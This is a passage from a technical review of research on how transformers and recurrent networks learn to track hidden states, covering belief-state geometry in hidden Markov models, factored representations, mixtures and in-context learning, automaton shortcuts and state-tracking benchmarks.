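Some of the comparisons are weaker than they look. A classical model with a three-token memory is a weak baseline, and a larger HMM might have approximated eight-token sequences much better. The Bloch Walk has the same weakness as Mess3, because its next-token forecast determines the point on the disc. The second quantum source, FRDN, avoids this problem because it has only two tokens while its beliefs vary in three dimensions. But one token resets the belief completely, so at most 16 beliefs can arise within eight tokens. Riechers and colleagues also ran each experiment with only one random seed.

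### Untrained networks and interventions

Riechers and colleagues reproduced the Mess3 fractal in transformers and recurrent networks, and an entrant in a hackathon co-hosted by Simplex reproduced it in recurrent networks. Nobody appears to have tried and failed to reproduce it. The most serious challenge comes from *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (X, 2026), which trained two-layer transformers on a different HMM, with four hidden states and six tokens. It used three versions of this HMM, all with the same hidden-state transitions. In the "easy" version, most tokens point clearly to one state, while in the "hard" version, the states emit nearly the same tokens.

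A linear probe recovered the belief states with an R² of 0.925 in the easy version, 0.849 in the medium one and 0.777 in the hard one. The same probe did about as well on an untrained transformer, and better on a plain record of the last four tokens, so these scores alone don't show that the transformer learned to represent belief states. The table gives the error as a Kullback-Leibler divergence, the extra loss from using one distribution in place of another. It is measured in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits), and lower is better.

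| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief probe on the trained network | 0.0291 | 0.0246 | 0.0029 |
| Belief probe on an untrained network | 0.0319 | 0.0247 | 0.0029 |
| Belief probe on the last four tokens | 0.0272 | 0.0114 | 0.0004 |
| Output error before intervention | 0.785 | 0.385 | 0.0393 |
| Output error after forcing the right state | 0.323 | 0.188 | 0.0223 |
| Output error after forcing a wrong state | 0.938 | 0.394 | 0.0228 |

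The lower half of the table reports a causal test. X sorted the activations into four clusters and matched each cluster to a hidden state. X then replaced the activation at one position with a cluster's average and compared the network's forecast with the tokens that the chosen state emits. In the easy and medium versions, using the right cluster brought the forecast much closer to those tokens, while using a wrong one did not. Similarly, when X swapped in real activations from other sequences, the forecast changed far more if the donor came from a different cluster.

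In the hard version, the choice of cluster made almost no difference, but we can learn little from this about trained transformers. X stopped training once a network came within 0.02 nats of the best possible loss. The emission probabilities published in X imply that, in the hard version, even predicting from the true hidden state would lower the loss by only about 0.019 nats compared with always predicting the average token frequencies. A network could therefore meet the stopping rule without learning to use its context.

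Early stopping may also explain why untrained networks did so well in the easy and medium versions, even though training clearly improved the fit in the earlier Mess3 experiments. X used only 1,200 training sequences and stopped at the threshold, whereas Shai and colleagues trained for a million epochs. Another possible reason is that the last few tokens almost determine the belief for X's source, so random weights preserve nearly enough information to recover it. Shai and colleagues compared the Mess3 fit across training but did not report a token-history baseline.

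If the layers are numbered from zero, as is usual, X changed the activations after the last layer, where a change affects only the forecast at that position. The test therefore shows that activations in the same cluster lead to similar forecasts, but it cannot show that the network carries a belief forward and updates it with the next token. To show that, an experimenter would have to change the belief at an earlier layer and check that the forecasts at later positions change as Bayes' rule predicts. None of these studies of single HMMs did so.

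### Where transformers learn HMMs poorly

Mess3 and RRXOR each have one fixed set of rules, which a network can absorb into its weights over millions of examples. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) instead generated a new HMM with five states and five tokens for every sequence and described its rules in a short header. The network would almost never see the same HMM twice, so it could not memorise the answers. A nine-layer transformer with 2.68 million parameters still matched the exact Bayesian predictions almost perfectly on sequences of 20 observations, the length used in training. Its uncertainty was off by 0.000075 bits on average.

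On longer sequences the error grew quickly, to 0.0125 bits at 30 observations and 0.0288 bits at 50. Both errors are small, but the error at 30 is more than 150 times the error at the training length. The network seems to have learned a procedure that is accurate over the range of lengths it was trained on and less accurate beyond it. If it had learned the recurrent rule itself, length would have mattered much less.

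Transformers fail to learn some other HMMs even at the sequence lengths they train on. *On Limitation of Transformer for Learning HMMs* (Hu, Liu and Jin, 2024) compared transformers of one to seven layers with a single-layer recurrent network, using five million sequences of 120 tokens from each source. The recurrent network trained faster on every source and had at least as good final accuracy. Shallow transformers also did well on randomly generated HMMs, because only the last few tokens matter much in such sources.

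The difficulty appeared in sources where early tokens never stop affecting the hidden state. In one of them, each token moves the state one step around a particular cycle, so the current state depends on every token so far. Each added layer roughly doubled the sequence length a transformer could handle. A natural explanation is that one layer can combine the effects of neighbouring tokens in pairs, the next can combine those pairs into fours, and so on, so that L layers can cover about 2ᴸ tokens. A recurrent network instead applies the same update for each new token.

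On most of these sources, Hu and colleagues trained the network to output the correct belief state, which is far more help than a language model gets. For one variant, CyclicHMM-HARD, the only training target was the next token. Its tokens are nearly always random and reveal the state only rarely, after a special marker. No transformer with up to seven layers learned to predict the revealed state, even for short sequences, but the recurrent network did. Hu and colleagues attribute the failure to long memory combined with scarce evidence about the hidden state. A good representation would have lowered the loss, so the incentive that prediction theory describes was present, but training did not find the solution.

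Recurrent networks do not always have an advantage. The LSTM, a common type, failed on Agarwal and colleagues' task, in which the rules change with every sequence. The two results are compatible, since a recurrent network can build one fixed update into its weights but may be less able to apply one it must look up in a header. For fixed rules and longer sequences, the evidence still favours recurrent networks. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) cites several studies in which transformers failed to track a state over sequences longer than those in training. It also reports that models perform better on longer sequences when they share more of what they learn across training lengths.

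The experiments that found clean belief geometry used contexts of eight or ten tokens. In Mess3, older tokens are also less informative about the current hidden state, so a network loses little by ignoring distant ones. These experiments were therefore unlikely to expose the weakness that Hu and colleagues found, and their success does not show that a transformer will form belief states for a source with a long memory and few clues to its hidden state.

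## Transformers trained on several hidden processes at once

The experiments on single HMMs leave out two features of ordinary text. The next word usually depends on several hidden variables at once, such as the topic, the tense, the speaker's mood and whether a quotation is still open. Training text also comes from many kinds of author. Ray and colleagues give the example of a sequence that begins "Do not make", which could come from an instruction manual or a Reddit comment, and a reader needs more words to find out which.

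Researchers have built some toy sources with parallel parts and others that are mixtures. In a source with parallel parts, several small processes run side by side, and each token reflects all of them. In a mixture, one of several processes produces the whole sequence, and the observer has to infer which. Two three-state processes have 3 × 3 = 9 joint states if they run in parallel but 3 + 3 = 6 states if they are alternatives, so the belief geometries differ.

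### When an observer can track parallel parts separately

Suppose a source has two parts with two hidden states each. A full belief gives a probability to each of the four combinations, so it varies in three dimensions. If the observer's beliefs about the two parts are independent, with probability a that the first part is in its first state and b that the second part is in its first state, the full belief is

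(ab, a(1 − b), (1 − a)b, (1 − a)(1 − b))

and the two numbers a and b determine all of it. Storing only a and b saves a dimension, but it works only if the beliefs are still independent after each new token.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai and colleagues give a condition that guarantees this, which they call conditional independence. For every token x, the matrix for the whole source must be a tensor product of one matrix for each part. With two parts, this means Tₓ = Aₓ ⊗ Bₓ. The entry for any joint move is then the first part's entry for its own move multiplied by the second part's entry for its move. If the current belief is also a product, α ⊗ β, the update gives

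(α ⊗ β)(Aₓ ⊗ Bₓ) = αAₓ ⊗ βBₓ

which is again a product. The observer can therefore update the belief about each part alone, using the ordinary rule. It follows that a linear map can convert the joint belief into a list of separate beliefs, each in its own subspace at right angles to the others, without losing information. The map only has to add up probabilities: ab plus a(1 − b) is a. This list is the factored representation.

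The theorem still holds if one part's behaviour depends on what another has just emitted, because the observer sees the emission. It fails when a token leaves the observer with correlated beliefs about the parts, because a list of separate beliefs cannot represent the correlation.

The saving grows quickly with the number of parts. A belief about one part with d states needs d − 1 dimensions, since the probabilities must sum to one. N such parts have dᴺ joint states, so the joint belief needs dᴺ − 1 dimensions, while the factored belief needs N(d − 1). For five parts with three states each, the joint belief needs 242 dimensions and the factored belief needs 10.

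### A source with five parts

Shai and colleagues built a source from three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks, the qubit-based process whose beliefs lie on a disc. Each part has a three-dimensional state vector, so representing a joint belief over all five parts takes 242 dimensions, while representing a separate belief for each part takes 10 in total. At every step, each Mess3 emits one of three symbols and each Bloch Walk emits one of four. Each combination of symbols is a separate token, which gives 3³ × 4² = 432 tokens, and a start-of-sequence marker brings the vocabulary to 433. The network receives only the token's number, so nothing in the input indicates that two tokens share, say, four of their five symbols.

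After training a four-layer transformer on this source, the researchers could recover the beliefs about all five parts with a linear map. That does not distinguish the two representations, because each part's belief is also a linear function of the joint belief. They therefore counted how many perpendicular directions they needed to account for 95% of the variance in the activations after the last layer. The count was about 100 before training and 11 afterwards. A factored representation should need 10 and a joint one 135. (The joint figure is below 242 because many of its dimensions vary very little.)

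The main network's residual stream had only 120 dimensions, too few to hold the joint representation. A network with 480 dimensions had ample room for it but produced a similar result, as did networks trained on sequences of 33 and 101 tokens instead of eight.

To test whether the parts occupied separate subspaces, Shai and colleagues varied the symbols of one part while holding the other four fixed, and measured how many dimensions the activations filled. The counts for the five parts added up to 14, while the pooled activations filled 12, so the subspaces shared few directions. Dimension counts can't establish that subspaces are orthogonal, since two lines that aren't perpendicular can also span two dimensions. A direct measure of overlap fell sharply during training, but only for the two main directions of each part. Those two directions contained most of the belief geometry, so the parts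 were approximately orthogonal where the theory requires it.

The separation begins in the token embeddings, before any attention. The trained embeddings had about 12 directions of appreciable size, the number needed to encode the five symbols, with two for each three-way choice and three for each four-way choice. The network had learned from sequence statistics alone which tokens share a symbol.

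Part of the result may also have a simpler explanation. When the parts are independent, a token's probability is the product of five symbol probabilities. The transformer's final scores represent the logarithm of that probability, which is a sum of five terms, so the scores for a perfect forecast need to vary in at most 12 dimensions. Any network that predicts well and discards information irrelevant to its next forecast would show a low dimension count after the last layer, so the count is weaker evidence about how the transformer tracks the parts in its middle layers.

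In a second source, Shai and colleagues made the five parts dependent by arranging them in a chain, where the symbol from one part selected the rules that the next part followed. This source still met the condition for factoring, and the trained network's activations needed 10 dimensions.

### When factoring loses information

Noise breaks the condition. Suppose two parts are each equally likely to be in state A or state B, and each emits its state's letter. Half the time, a noisy channel replaces the pair of letters with one of the four possible pairs at random. An observer who reads AA should consider the pair equally likely to be genuine or random. The probability that both parts are in state A is then 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 0.625. Each part separately has a 0.75 chance of being in state A, but multiplying these chances gives 0.5625. The separate beliefs leave out the correlation that arises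 because a genuine pair shows both states correctly.

Shai and colleagues applied this kind of noise to their five independent parts, replacing 0.1% to 50% of tokens. At every noise level, the activations first collapsed to about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps. At up to 5% noise, they stayed close to the factored form. At 10% or more, they gradually spread into more dimensions as training continued to lower the loss.

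The researchers conclude that transformers have an inductive bias towards factoring, meaning that training tends to find factored solutions even where another solution would predict better. As evidence, they note that at high noise the network later recovers a substantial amount of predictive information that the factored stage leaves out. The results fit this explanation, but also a more general one. If training makes the largest improvements first, and the separate beliefs improve prediction more than the correlations between them do, a factored stage would come first without any special tendency to factor. Testing a source whose correlations matter as much as its separate parts would help distinguish the two explanations.

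The effect is less sharp in recurrent networks. Linear maps recovered all five parts from every network tested. In a simple recurrent network, 10 dimensions captured 95% of the variance when the state had 32 dimensions, and about 16 did when it had 64. LSTMs spread their activations over more dimensions, even with a 32-dimensional state. A recurrent network with 256 dimensions, enough for the joint representation, still learned something closer to the factored one. Factoring therefore does not depend on attention, but architecture affects how compact the result is, for unknown reasons.

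### Two coins and two kinds of uncertainty

With alternative sources, an observer may be unsure both which source is active and what state it is in. The two biased coins from earlier involve only the first kind of uncertainty. With the same biases and equal starting odds, the probability of coin A after h heads and t tails is

w_A = (3/4)ʰ(1/4)ᵗ / [(3/4)ʰ(1/4)ᵗ + (1/4)ʰ(3/4)ᵗ]

The numerator depends only on coin A, and coin B enters only through the denominator, the total that makes the two probabilities sum to one. Each coin has a single hidden state, so an observer who knows which coin it is also knows its hidden state.

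The second kind of uncertainty appears when a source has several states. Suppose the source is either a fair coin, which emits 0 or 1, or the Z1R process, which repeatedly emits a 0, a 1 and then a random bit. At first, the observer thinks the two are equally likely.

| Tokens seen | Fair coin | Z1R, in S0 | Z1R, in S1 | Z1R, in SR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 |
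| 1, 1 | 3/5 | 2/5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 3/7 | 0 | 4/7 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, 1 | 3/11 | 0 | 0 | 8/11 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In each row, the last three columns add up to the probability of Z1R. Dividing them by that sum gives the belief an observer would hold if Z1R were the only possible source. After 1, 1, that observer would be certain of S0, but here Z1R has a total probability of only 2/5. A third 1 rules Z1R out, because S0 cannot emit a 1.

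The same split holds for any set of alternatives. The belief is a list of blocks (w_A η_A, w_B η_B, …), where w is the weight on a source and η is the belief about its state. When a token arrives, the observer updates each η as if that source were the only one, multiplies each w by the token's probability under that source, and rescales the weights to sum to one. Each source therefore has its own shape in the belief geometry. The shape grows as evidence favours the source and shrinks towards a point as evidence goes against it. Ray and colleagues call this geometry "telescoping".

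### A mixture of two Mess3 processes

Ray and colleagues tested this prediction on a mixture of two Mess3 processes with different settings. Both processes use the same three tokens, so no single token shows which process produced it. Each training sequence was 127 tokens long and came from one of the two processes, chosen with equal probability. The predicted geometry is a pair of cones filled with fractals.

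The cones appeared in a four-layer transformer trained only on next-token prediction. A linear map from the activations after the third layer recovered the network's beliefs with an R² of about 0.985, compared with about 0.45 for an untrained network. The fit improved as the loss fell. When the context left little doubt about the source, the activations filled fewer dimensions, as expected if the unlikely source's cone had shrunk to almost nothing.

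Next-token forecasts vary in only two dimensions, so they could produce the original Mess3 fractal but cannot produce the cones on their own. The overall R² could still be high despite errors in the finer detail. When the weight on a source is close to zero, its whole cone is tiny, so mistakes about its state barely affect the score.

The clean geometry also depends on small initial weights, which Ray and colleagues drew from a distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02, below their software's default. Drawing on deep learning theory, they suggest that a network with large initial weights may learn "lazily", barely changing its weights and predicting by recombining the random features it started with. Small initial weights encourage "rich" learning, in which the network builds new features. Ray and colleagues give no figures for larger initial weights, so the strength of the effect is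 unclear.

### How inference about sources produces in-context learning

A network that infers which source it is reading adapts to its prompt without changing its weights. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue that pretraining makes such adaptation inevitable. Let h₁ be the average uncertainty about the first token, h₂ the average uncertainty about the second given the first, and so on. The lowest possible expected loss on a sequence of L tokens is

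h₁ + h₂ + … + h_L

A model can reach this minimum only by matching the corresponding h at every position. If the source is stationary, meaning its statistics do not depend on position in the sequence, h never increases from one position to the next, because extra context cannot increase average uncertainty. A model close to the minimum must therefore predict later tokens at least as well as earlier ones, whatever its architecture.

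This derivation defines in-context learning broadly, as any decrease in loss with more context. A source that never emits two 1s in a row meets this definition, even though only the previous token helps predict the next one. The derivation also assumes that training gets close to the minimum loss, which did not happen on some of the long-memory HMMs. Its consequences are more interesting for mixtures, where the model has to infer a property of the whole sequence.

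Riechers and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from N coins with evenly spaced biases and then tested them on a fair coin. The loss rose and then fell over the sequence, as their equations predicted. An example with three equally likely coins, which land heads with probability 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, shows why. Before any flips, an ideal observer gives heads a probability of 1/2, which is correct for the fair coin. One head shifts weight towards the third coin and raises the forecast to 0.583, which increases the expected loss on the fair coin from 1 bit to 1.02. The loss falls again only after a longer run of flips provides evidence that the coin is fair. A model's performance on one source therefore depends on which other sources were in its training data.

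With a very large number of coins, the average excess loss from not knowing which coin is being flipped approaches 1/(2ℓ) nats after ℓ flips, so doubling the context halves it. The loss of language models trained on natural text also falls as a power law as the context grows. Riechers and colleagues note that nested grammar can produce a power law too, so we can't conclude from the curve alone that a model is inferring the source of its text.

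Another experiment mixed two sources that differed only in whether "Wonka" or "Dursley" followed "Mr.". Once the name has appeared, a good predictor will predict the same name after every later "Mr.". Transformers can do this with an induction head, an attention circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. The training loss showed the bump that researchers associate with the formation of induction heads. A recurrent network without attention showed the same bump, which suggests that the bump reflects the structure of the task as well as the transformer's circuit.

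*Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) describes how attention could do this kind of weighing. In the source they study, each token depends on one of the previous m tokens, and the probability of each distance back is hidden and changes from sequence to sequence. They construct a three-layer transformer that infers those probabilities. The first layer estimates how likely each distance is to explain each token, the second averages these estimates over the sequence, and the third uses the averages to weight the earlier tokens in its forecast. This approximates the Bayesian answer when evidence is limited, and trained transformers developed attention patterns close to those in the construction. However, the network infers which earlier tokens matter, not which of several stateful sources produced the sequence.

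The derivation by Riechers and colleagues covers only sources in the training mixture. Lowering the training loss can even worsen predictions on new sources. In *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, Cagnetta and Christensen (2026) generated documents from D topics, each a fixed set of probabilities over K tokens. A network can predict such documents in two ways. It can store the D topics and infer which one produced the document, as with the coins. Or it can ignore the stored topics and estimate each token's probability from the document itself, as (count + 1)/(t + K) after t tokens. The second method works equally well on topics absent from training.

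With enough topics, transformers learned the counting rule first. They switched to using the stored topics once the number of training tokens passed roughly D × K, the number of probabilities that define the topics. Their loss on training topics then fell further, while their loss on new topics rose. With 64 possible tokens and only 32 topics, the trained network predicted documents on new topics worse than a uniform guess would. With 8,192 topics, it performed about as well as the counting rule on both training and new topics. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that a network must eventually replace the general rule with stored topics as data from a fixed set of topics accumulate, unless something limits its size or training. Ordinary text has no fixed list of topics, so their formula can't be used to predict which behaviour a natural-language model will show.

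### The extrapolation to natural-language models

The experiments show that small transformers can find five parallel parts, or represent the beliefs for two alternative HMMs, when the data have exactly that structure. Shai and colleagues consider it plausible that larger models also factor. They argue that a model of ordinary text must track so many variables that it could fit them into its residual stream only by factoring, which takes exponentially fewer dimensions. With twenty three-state parts, for example, a joint belief would need about 3.5 billion dimensions and a factored one 40. This is a good argument that no natural-language model holds a complete joint belief over many variables, but a model could also avoid needing one by dropping some variables or keeping the correlations among only a few.

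Exact factoring is also less likely with words than with the toy tokens. Each toy token specified the symbol of every part, but it is often unclear which variable a word reflects. The word "sick" may suggest that a message is about illness or that its writer uses slang, and learning that one is true makes the other less likely. Beliefs about topic and style then become correlated, as beliefs about the five parts did under noise.

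Ray and colleagues expect real training data to produce a hierarchy, with weights on groups of similar sources, weights on the sources within each group, and beliefs about the state of each source. If so, each active source would fill a subspace of several dimensions, and a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a sum of a few single directions, may split up structures that belong together. Ray and colleagues tested only two sources, and the source never changed within a sequence, but real text can change source partway through, as when a newspaper article quotes a politician. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that testing these ideas on large models will require new ways to find the subspaces without knowing the hidden states beforehand. Researchers who searched for belief geometry in Google's Gemma faced the same problem.

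## Transformers trained on formal languages, automata and programs

Someone who knows the rules of an automaton, grammar or program can often work out its hidden state exactly, whereas an observer of a hidden Markov model can usually only assign probabilities to the possible states. Researchers can therefore study how a trained network computes the right state. This matters because two networks that agree on every familiar input may compute the state differently, and then fail on different unfamiliar inputs.

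### What a reader has to track

A finite automaton is a fixed list of states plus a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the next token. The parity automaton has two states, even and odd. A 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it unchanged, so starting from even, the sequence 1, 0, 1, 1 ends in odd. Someone reading the sequence needs to remember only the current state, not the tokens that led to it.

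A context-free grammar is a set of rules for replacing a symbol with other symbols. With the rules S → (S)S, S → [S]S and S → nothing, the symbol S can grow into any correctly nested string of brackets, such as ([])(). After "([", the square bracket has to close before the round one. The hidden state is therefore a stack, a list of the brackets still open, with the latest on top. Nesting can go arbitrarily deep, so no finite set of states covers every stack. English also nests clauses, though usually less deeply. In "the keys that the man lost are on the table", the reader has to remember "keys" through the clause about the man to expect "are".

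### Parsing an artificial grammar

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, built grammars that are much harder to parse than brackets. Each grammar has seven levels, and each rule replaces a symbol with two or three symbols from the level below. In the hardest grammars, every level under the root has only three symbols, so a short run of tokens could belong to many constituents. Strings are typically 200 to 350 tokens long. The standard way to parse them is dynamic programming, which finds the constituents each short span could form, stores the results, and combines them to parse longer spans.

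The researchers trained transformers the size of the smallest GPT-2 on 4.9 billion tokens of such strings, without giving them the rules or the parse trees. They then probed the last layer for the symbols above each token in the tree. On the hardest grammar, the probe identified between 93% and 100% of the symbols correctly, depending on the level, in a network that encodes relative positions, compared with between 45% and 71% in an untrained network. This probe had access to the activations at every position in the string, including later ones, so its accuracy does not show what the network had computed by a given point. A narrower probe gives evidence of this, because it recovered a constituent's symbol accurately using only the activations at the end of that constituent and at the positions immediately next to it.

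Attention patterns also resembled dynamic programming. After subtracting the average attention at each distance, Allen-Zhu and Li found that positions at the end of a constituent attended strongly to the ends of adjacent earlier constituents, where a dynamic program would look up its stored answers. However, they did not intervene on these attention heads. The full probe also recovered the symbols about equally well from a comparison network whose attention was fixed in advance and did not depend on the tokens, so a high probe score on these grammars is compatible with more than one way of parsing.

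It is unclear whether models of English need anything similar. Allen-Zhu and Li rejected a grammar derived from a standard collection of parsed English sentences because it was too easy. Its sentences average 28 tokens, nearby words are usually enough to determine which constituent a word belongs to, and networks with about 100,000 parameters learned it well. A network therefore has less need to learn dynamic programming for ordinary syntax than for the artificial grammars.

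### Following a robot through a program

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a 350-million-parameter transformer on programs that steer a robot around an 8 × 8 grid. Each training example gave a specification, made up of five pairs of starting and final grids, followed by a program of six to ten commands that turns each starting grid into its final one. The hidden state, which is the robot's situation partway through the program, never appears in the training text. After training, the transformer wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new specifications.

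Jin and Rinard trained probes on the network's activations as it wrote each program, to predict the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle. The probes could succeed by learning to execute the commands, even if the activations contained only a record of them. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed what the commands mean, recomputed the robot's path under the new meanings and trained new probes on the same activations. If the activations held only a record of the commands, the new probes should have done as well as the old ones.

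| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right turns swapped | Meanings reassigned among all commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer perceptron | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer perceptron | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The probes always scored best with the original meanings, which is evidence that the network had represented something about the robot, though it is hard to say how much. Swapping left and right creates a mirror-image task of nearly equal difficulty, but it lowered the scores by only 2 to 6 points, perhaps because a probe can work out the mirrored path from the real one. The other change lowered them more, but it also made four of the five commands turn the robot instead of two, so the probes faced a different task. The two-layer probe reached 76% even on meanings the network had never learned, so its 82% on the original meanings would be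 weak evidence without the control. Jin and Rinard changed the meanings but not the activations, so they did not test whether the network uses the robot's state to choose commands.

### How a shallow network skips the steps

A recurrent network can follow an automaton by applying the automaton's update rule once per token. A 12-layer transformer reading 100 tokens has too few layers to make 100 successive updates, but Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that it can follow the automaton without them. They call a solution a shortcut if the number of layers it needs grows more slowly than the sequence length.

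A one-layer transformer can compute parity with a shortcut. On the sequence 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, an automaton that reads one token at a time passes through the states odd, odd, even, odd, odd and even. An attention head that attends equally to all six tokens instead computes their average, 4/6. Multiplying this by the length gives the number of 1s, which is four, and the multi-layer perceptron maps four to "even". The network reaches the same answer as the automaton, but its intermediate quantity is a count, not an automaton state.

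This solution fails when the count is unfamiliar, because an ordinary perceptron learns which counts are even from the counts it has seen. Only about one in a thousand random 100-bit sequences has more than 65 ones, and one with 80 would almost certainly not appear among a million. A model that read the sequence step by step would still handle it. As predicted, Liu and colleagues found that transformers trained on equal proportions of 0s and 1s became less accurate as the proportion changed, and did worst on counts that were rare in training. The transformers also failed on longer sequences, while an LSTM stayed perfectly accurate in both tests.

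A second kind of shortcut works for every finite automaton. The transformer treats each token as an operation and combines neighbouring operations before applying them. Suppose three objects start in the order ABC, and four tokens in turn swap the first two, the last two, the first two again and then the last two again. Applying the swaps one at a time gives BAC, BCA, CBA and CAB. A transformer can instead use one layer to combine each pair of swaps into a single operation, "move the first object to the end", and a second layer to combine the two resulting operations. Moving the first object to the end twice turns ABC into BCA and then CAB. Each further layer doubles the number of tokens combined, the same growth that transformers showed on HMMs with long memories.

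For many automata, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can simulate the automaton at any sequence length. No such transformer can track permutations of five objects unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. In practice, training was unstable, but the best of 20 training runs exceeded 99% accuracy on each of 19 automata, with sequences of 100 tokens. When Liu and colleagues had a transformer write down each intermediate state and favour recent tokens, it learned a step-by-step solution and remained accurate on longer sequences.

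A probe that finds the correct state in such a network therefore does not show that the network simulates the process. The network may compute that state without computing the earlier ones, and the computation may have limits that cannot be detected from the state alone.

### Permutation tracking in pretrained models

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked for these algorithms in models pretrained on natural text. They fine-tuned Pythia and GPT-2 models on a million sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects, training them to predict the objects' arrangement after each permutation. They also trained the same architectures from random weights.

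To tell the algorithms apart, Li and colleagues changed the first permutation in a sequence, which changed the answer. They then restored the original activations for the first part of the sequence at one layer and checked whether the original answer returned. If a network uses what they call the associative algorithm, combining operations in pairs and then in pairs of pairs, the influence of the first permutation should reach twice as far along the sequence with each layer, and so the stretch of activations they need to restore should also double. Some models fitted this pattern. Others first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible arrangements, and then used the associative method to find the right one among the rest. No model updated the arrangement one step at a time. Both kinds were accurate up to about the training length and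 then failed abruptly, though the purely associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences.

Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if pretrained and the parity-first one if not, while GPT-2 models split about evenly in both cases. Li and colleagues produced the same preference as in pretrained Pythia without natural text. They first trained randomly initialized networks to predict the next token in artificial documents, each of which simply used some tokens more often than others, and these networks always went on to learn the associative algorithm. Pretraining on text may therefore have given Pythia only a helpful starting point, rather than a skill at combining operations that it later reused. The study leaves open whether any model uses the associative algorithm to follow situations described in language.

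*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on pretrained models without fine-tuning. The models read English descriptions of seven boxes, followed by instructions to put in, remove or move objects, and had to complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". At the last word before the answer in CodeLlama-13B, linear probes identified whether a mentioned object was in the queried box with nearly 90% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The accuracy of probes for which box each mentioned object was in stayed below 30%. The model had gathered the information needed to answer without keeping an up-to-date record of all the boxes. It also did not work through the queried box's earlier contents from layer to layer.

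These probes do not directly rule out the associative algorithm, whose intermediate results are combined operations rather than earlier states. How the models handle removals is better evidence against it. Tang and colleagues found that "remove the pill from Box 0" attaches a tag to "pill" that makes the model less likely to name a pill in any box. As they predicted from this, when Box 0 and Box 3 each held a pill and the text removed the one in Box 0, CodeLlama-13B wrongly left the pill out of Box 3 in 56% of cases and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 27%. Erasing the tag at a single layer corrected nearly three-quarters of these errors in both models. Tang and colleagues suspect that models can rely on this method because the instructions name each object. In the permutation task, instructions specify only positions, so a network has to work out which object each instruction moves.

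*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, whose problems update a set of variables in one of four ways. The easiest kind only sets constants. The next overwrites variables with new values, the third adds to their current values, and the hardest also swaps variables with one another. Transformers with 275 million parameters, trained on these problems, did not fully learn the swaps even at the lengths used in training. Hybrid networks, which mix attention with recurrent layers, did learn them at those lengths. But Olmo-3-Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter hybrid pretrained on ordinary text and code, performed at chance on swaps at every length, as did the other pretrained open models. Since much smaller hybrids could learn the task, architecture alone does not explain why pretraining failed to give Olmo-3-Hybrid a general method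 for following swaps.

Much stronger models do better. On StateBench, Claude Opus 5.5, two versions of GPT-6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash handled constants and overwriting well, but on additions and swaps their accuracy fell to chance once inputs reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. These tests measured only answers, so they cannot show which algorithm the models used when they succeeded on shorter inputs.

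Most of the toy experiments gave the network the correct state after every step, which ordinary pretraining does not. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) came closer to ordinary pretraining by writing permutations as code that occasionally prints a variable, and training on next-token prediction. Transformers still failed, while recurrent networks suited to state tracking succeeded. Liu and colleagues had also found earlier that transformers struggled when training revealed the state only some of the time.

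### Training on formal languages before natural language

Training on brackets might help a network learn English if bracket matching and English syntax require related computations. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, tested this by training Pythia models briefly on a formal language and then on web text. The most helpful formal language was k-Shuffle Dyck, in which every bracket must close but pairs may cross, as in ([)]. Without the formal language, a one-billion-parameter model needed 1.63 billion tokens to reach a certain loss. When it was first trained on about 30 million tokens of brackets, it needed 1.10 billion in total, 33% fewer.

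Control experiments on a smaller model link the benefit to the structure of the brackets. Starting with random strings, or with strings that repeat themselves, made the later loss worse. Artificial text that matched the brackets' short-range statistics but ignored the pairing rule helped less than the brackets themselves. Too much bracket training was also harmful, and even with the best amount, the model got worse at some kinds of grammatical judgement.

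Hu and colleagues then tested whether the model kept using what it had learned. After the bracket stage, they identified the half of the attention heads that mattered most for predicting brackets. They then trained the full model on web text and disabled the other half. The model predicted text and judged grammar better with the bracket heads than with randomly chosen halves, and it did poorly with only the other half. This shows that the same components stayed in use, but it does not establish a shared mechanism, because the test measures how much the heads matter, not what they compute. A head that first paired brackets could later learn to do something else that is also important.

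A follow-up, *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026), suggests that attention is only part of the explanation. The researchers trained models on simple tasks such as sorting a list or removing duplicates, and then on much larger amounts of ordinary data. These models reached the same loss as models that skipped the first stage, with 55% of the web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics. The researchers then carried over only some of the weights from the first stage and reset the rest. The attention layers mattered more for code without comments, while the multi-layer perceptrons mattered more for natural language, although they process each position separately and so cannot match brackets on their own. In small models tested on algorithmic tasks, the benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the training sequences or the learned weights within each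 layer. The benefit therefore depends on how the weights are arranged and not merely on their size, but none of these tests identifies an algorithm that the two stages share.

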